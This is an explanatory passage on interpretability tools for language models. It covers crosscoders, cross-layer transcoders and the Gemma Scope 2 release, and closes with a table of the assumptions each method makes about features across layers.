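A crosscoder gives each latent a separate direction at every layer it covers. Suppose a model has two features at layer 1, combines them into a third at layers 3 and 4, and keeps all three through layer 5. An ideal crosscoder would use three latents, while separate SAEs for each layer would use 13, because the two original features appear at five layers each and the third at three.

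Let $a^\ell(x)$ be the activation at layer $\ell$ for token $x$. The encoder combines all the layers into a single set of latent activations:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_\ell W_e^\ell\, a^\ell(x) + b_e\right)$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each layer then has its own decoder:

$$\hat a^\ell(x) = W_d^\ell f(x) + b_d^\ell$$

A latent for plural nouns can therefore write along direction a at layer 1 and direction c at layer 2, so one latent is enough for network 2. Training minimises

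$$\sum_\ell \lVert a^\ell(x) - \hat a^\ell(x)\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\sum_\ell \lVert W_{d,i}^\ell\rVert$$

where $W_{d,i}^\ell$ is the direction of latent $i$ at layer $\ell$ and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the sparsity penalty. A latent with an activation of 2 and directions of length 1 at two layers has a penalty of 4, the same as two separate latents with one layer each. The penalty therefore gives no discount for spanning layers. An alternative takes the square root of the summed squares of the lengths, which lowers the penalty in this example to 2.8 and so favours latents that span layers. Lindsey and colleagues used the first version in all their experiments, partly because its loss is comparable with that of ordinary SAEs.

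A crosscoder trained on all layers of an 18-layer model had a much lower loss than 18 separate SAEs with the same total number of latents, so the layers must contain a lot of redundant information. But a crosscoder with 10,000 latents takes as much computation to train as 18 SAEs with 10,000 latents each. In large training runs, the crosscoder needed about twice as much computation as the separate SAEs to reach the same loss. Its main advantage was that it could describe the whole model's activity with far fewer active latents.

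Most latents were strongest at one layer and weaker above and below it. The decline was sudden for some latents but often gradual, and many had substantial strength at most or all layers. Their directions were much more stable across layers than expected by chance, but still drifted considerably, even across layers where the latent remained strong. The amount of drift varied a lot between latents. A shared SAE gives each latent only one direction, so it would tend to use several latents to represent a feature whose direction changes faster.

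Some of the drift seems to occur inside the MLPs. Lindsey and colleagues trained another crosscoder on the residual stream just before an MLP and on the MLP's output. Its latents fell into three distinct groups: features found only before the MLP, only after it, and on both sides. For features found on both sides, the directions before and after were only weakly similar, so the MLP apparently passes on many features along new directions. The features found only after the MLP, which it had newly computed, were often more abstract. One responded to words for uniqueness in general, and its strongest inputs were latents for individual words such as "special" and "exceptional". This is an anecdotal example of composition within a single layer.

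Lindsey and colleagues also tested whether some number of neighbouring layers forms a natural unit. They restricted each latent to a window of $K$ layers and varied $K$ from 1 (equivalent to separate SAEs) up to the whole model. The loss changed roughly linearly, and no window size offered a particularly good compromise between performance and compute. If features typically lasted for a certain number of layers, or stopped at shared boundaries, one might expect a bend in this curve.

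Each crosscoder latent has one activation per token, shared by all layers. If a latent writes twice as strongly to layer 5 as to layer 4 for one token, it does so for every token. A single latent therefore cannot represent a feature that appears at layer 2 for one token and at layer 6 for another, which is the pattern that Lawson and colleagues found in the Pythia models. They considered and rejected a similar design, in which one SAE takes the activations of all layers joined into one long vector. They argued that attention can change the information at a token position so much between layers that it may not make sense to describe all of it with one set of latents.

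Crosscoder latents may also span fewer layers than they appear to. *fmxcoders* (2026), which proposes a modified crosscoder, finds that standard crosscoders spread a latent's decoder directions evenly over the layers, but on average only one or two layers drive its activation. For example, a latent might detect "Texas" almost entirely from layer 3 and then help predict the activations of the other layers. The length of a latent's decoder direction at each layer would then be a poor guide to where the model represents the feature.

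The modified version has fewer independent weights and randomly hides layers during training, so that latents cannot rely on just one layer. On GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 2B, it reduced the reconstruction error by 25–50% and raised average probing scores by 10 to 30 points. It scored higher than separate SAEs on probing, while the standard crosscoder scored lower than them. Latents that depended on several layers tended to detect concepts, such as US states or negative emotions, while those that depended on few tended to detect types of characters or syntactic tokens. Hiding layers pushes latents to span more layers, so their greater span is not independent evidence about the model, but the lower error and higher probing scores suggest that the span is not just an artefact.

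Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, used crosscoders to compare two models instead of several layers, and found that latents exclusive to one model tended to fire often and respond to several unrelated things. If the same happens when comparing layers, latents that appear specific to one layer would need extra checking.

### Cross-layer transcoders

Transcoders imitate a model's MLPs instead of reconstructing its activations. An ordinary transcoder predicts a single MLP's output from its input. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent can also contribute to the predicted outputs of later MLPs. Lindsey and colleagues described early experiments with this design, and Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic developed it further in 2025.

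If $f^k$ holds the activations of the latents that take their input from layer $k$, the prediction for the MLP at layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat m^\ell = \sum_{k\le\ell} W_d^{k\to\ell} f^k + b^\ell$$

A cross-layer transcoder reconstructs the MLP output of layer 3 by adding contributions from the latents of layers 1, 2 and 3, each through a different decoder. A latent can only influence its own layer and later ones, which matches the order in which the model computes. For a 12-layer model, ordinary transcoders need 12 decoders, while a cross-layer transcoder needs 12 + 11 + ... + 1 = 78, so the number of decoders grows roughly with the square of the number of layers.

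Cross-layer transcoders can give shorter explanations. Suppose the MLP at layer 3 detects a plural noun and the MLPs at layers 4 and 5 strengthen that signal. Ordinary transcoders would represent this as a chain of three latents, while a cross-layer transcoder could use one latent that writes to all three layers. However, the model's layer-5 MLP may be responding to what layer 4 added. Lindsey and colleagues warn that an explanation that skips such intermediate steps probably differs from the model's causal process. Cross-layer transcoders also leave out what attention computes, which has to be analysed separately.

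Transcoders that write to several layers do not necessarily imitate the MLPs more accurately. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) compares cross-layer and ordinary transcoders in an image model. When the transcoders replaced the MLPs only for the token that summarises the image, the cross-layer version did as well as the ordinary one or slightly better. When they replaced the MLPs for all tokens, the two performed similarly. Both stayed close to the original model's performance when they replaced only later layers, and both got worse when they replaced every layer for every token. The cross-layer version's advantage in this study was that it shows how much each layer's latents contribute to later layers.

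### What Gemma Scope 2 provides

Several of the matching studies used public collections of SAEs. One such collection, Llama Scope, has 256 SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* notes that such collections often contain redundant features, and that it can be hard to tell which SAE is relevant to a given input.

The largest recent addition is Gemma Scope 2, for Google's Gemma 3 models. *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs and transcoders for every layer of five model sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It also describes multi-layer tools for analysing computations that extend across layers. These include cross-layer transcoders, which Google DeepMind (2025) says should make multi-step computations easier to decipher.

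According to Google's model card *gemma scope 2 4b it*, the crosscoders in the release cover four layers of the residual stream together, and each latent writes only to its own layer and later ones. The four layers are far apart, at relative depths of 25%, 50%, 65% and 85%, so a crosscoder trained on them can show which features survive over long distances but not what happens in between. The cross-layer transcoders cover all the MLPs, but only in the two smallest models.

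Gemma Scope 2 therefore keeps separate SAEs for neighbouring layers and adds the multi-layer tools. Its developers have the resources to train an SAE for every layer, so they have less need for the compute savings that motivate Group-SAE. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* also reports that the team has made fundamental research on SAEs and similar tools a lower priority.

### What each method holds constant

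| Method | What it assumes stays the same across layers | What it would miss if the assumption failed |
|---|---|---|
| Group-SAE | a feature's direction within each group | a feature that changes direction would look like several separate features |
| Multi-layer SAE | a feature's direction across the whole model | the same, with more room for drift because the layers are further apart |
| Multi-layer SAE with a tuned lens | a feature's direction after translation towards the final layer | continuity in features that the translation does not line up |
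| One-to-one matching of latents | direction and scale, with exactly one counterpart for each latent | features that split, merge, appear or disappear |
| Feature flow | direction from one part of the model to the next | the earlier form of a feature that has turned, which would then look new |
| Correlation between latents | the tokens on which a feature is active, and its relative strength on them | continuity in features that become more general or more specific |
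| Crosscoder | the tokens on which a feature is active, and the ratio of its strengths at different layers | a feature that appears at different layers for different tokens |
| Cross-layer transcoder | a latent's effect on each later MLP output, in proportion to its activation | later MLPs that recompute the feature or respond to it differently in different contexts |
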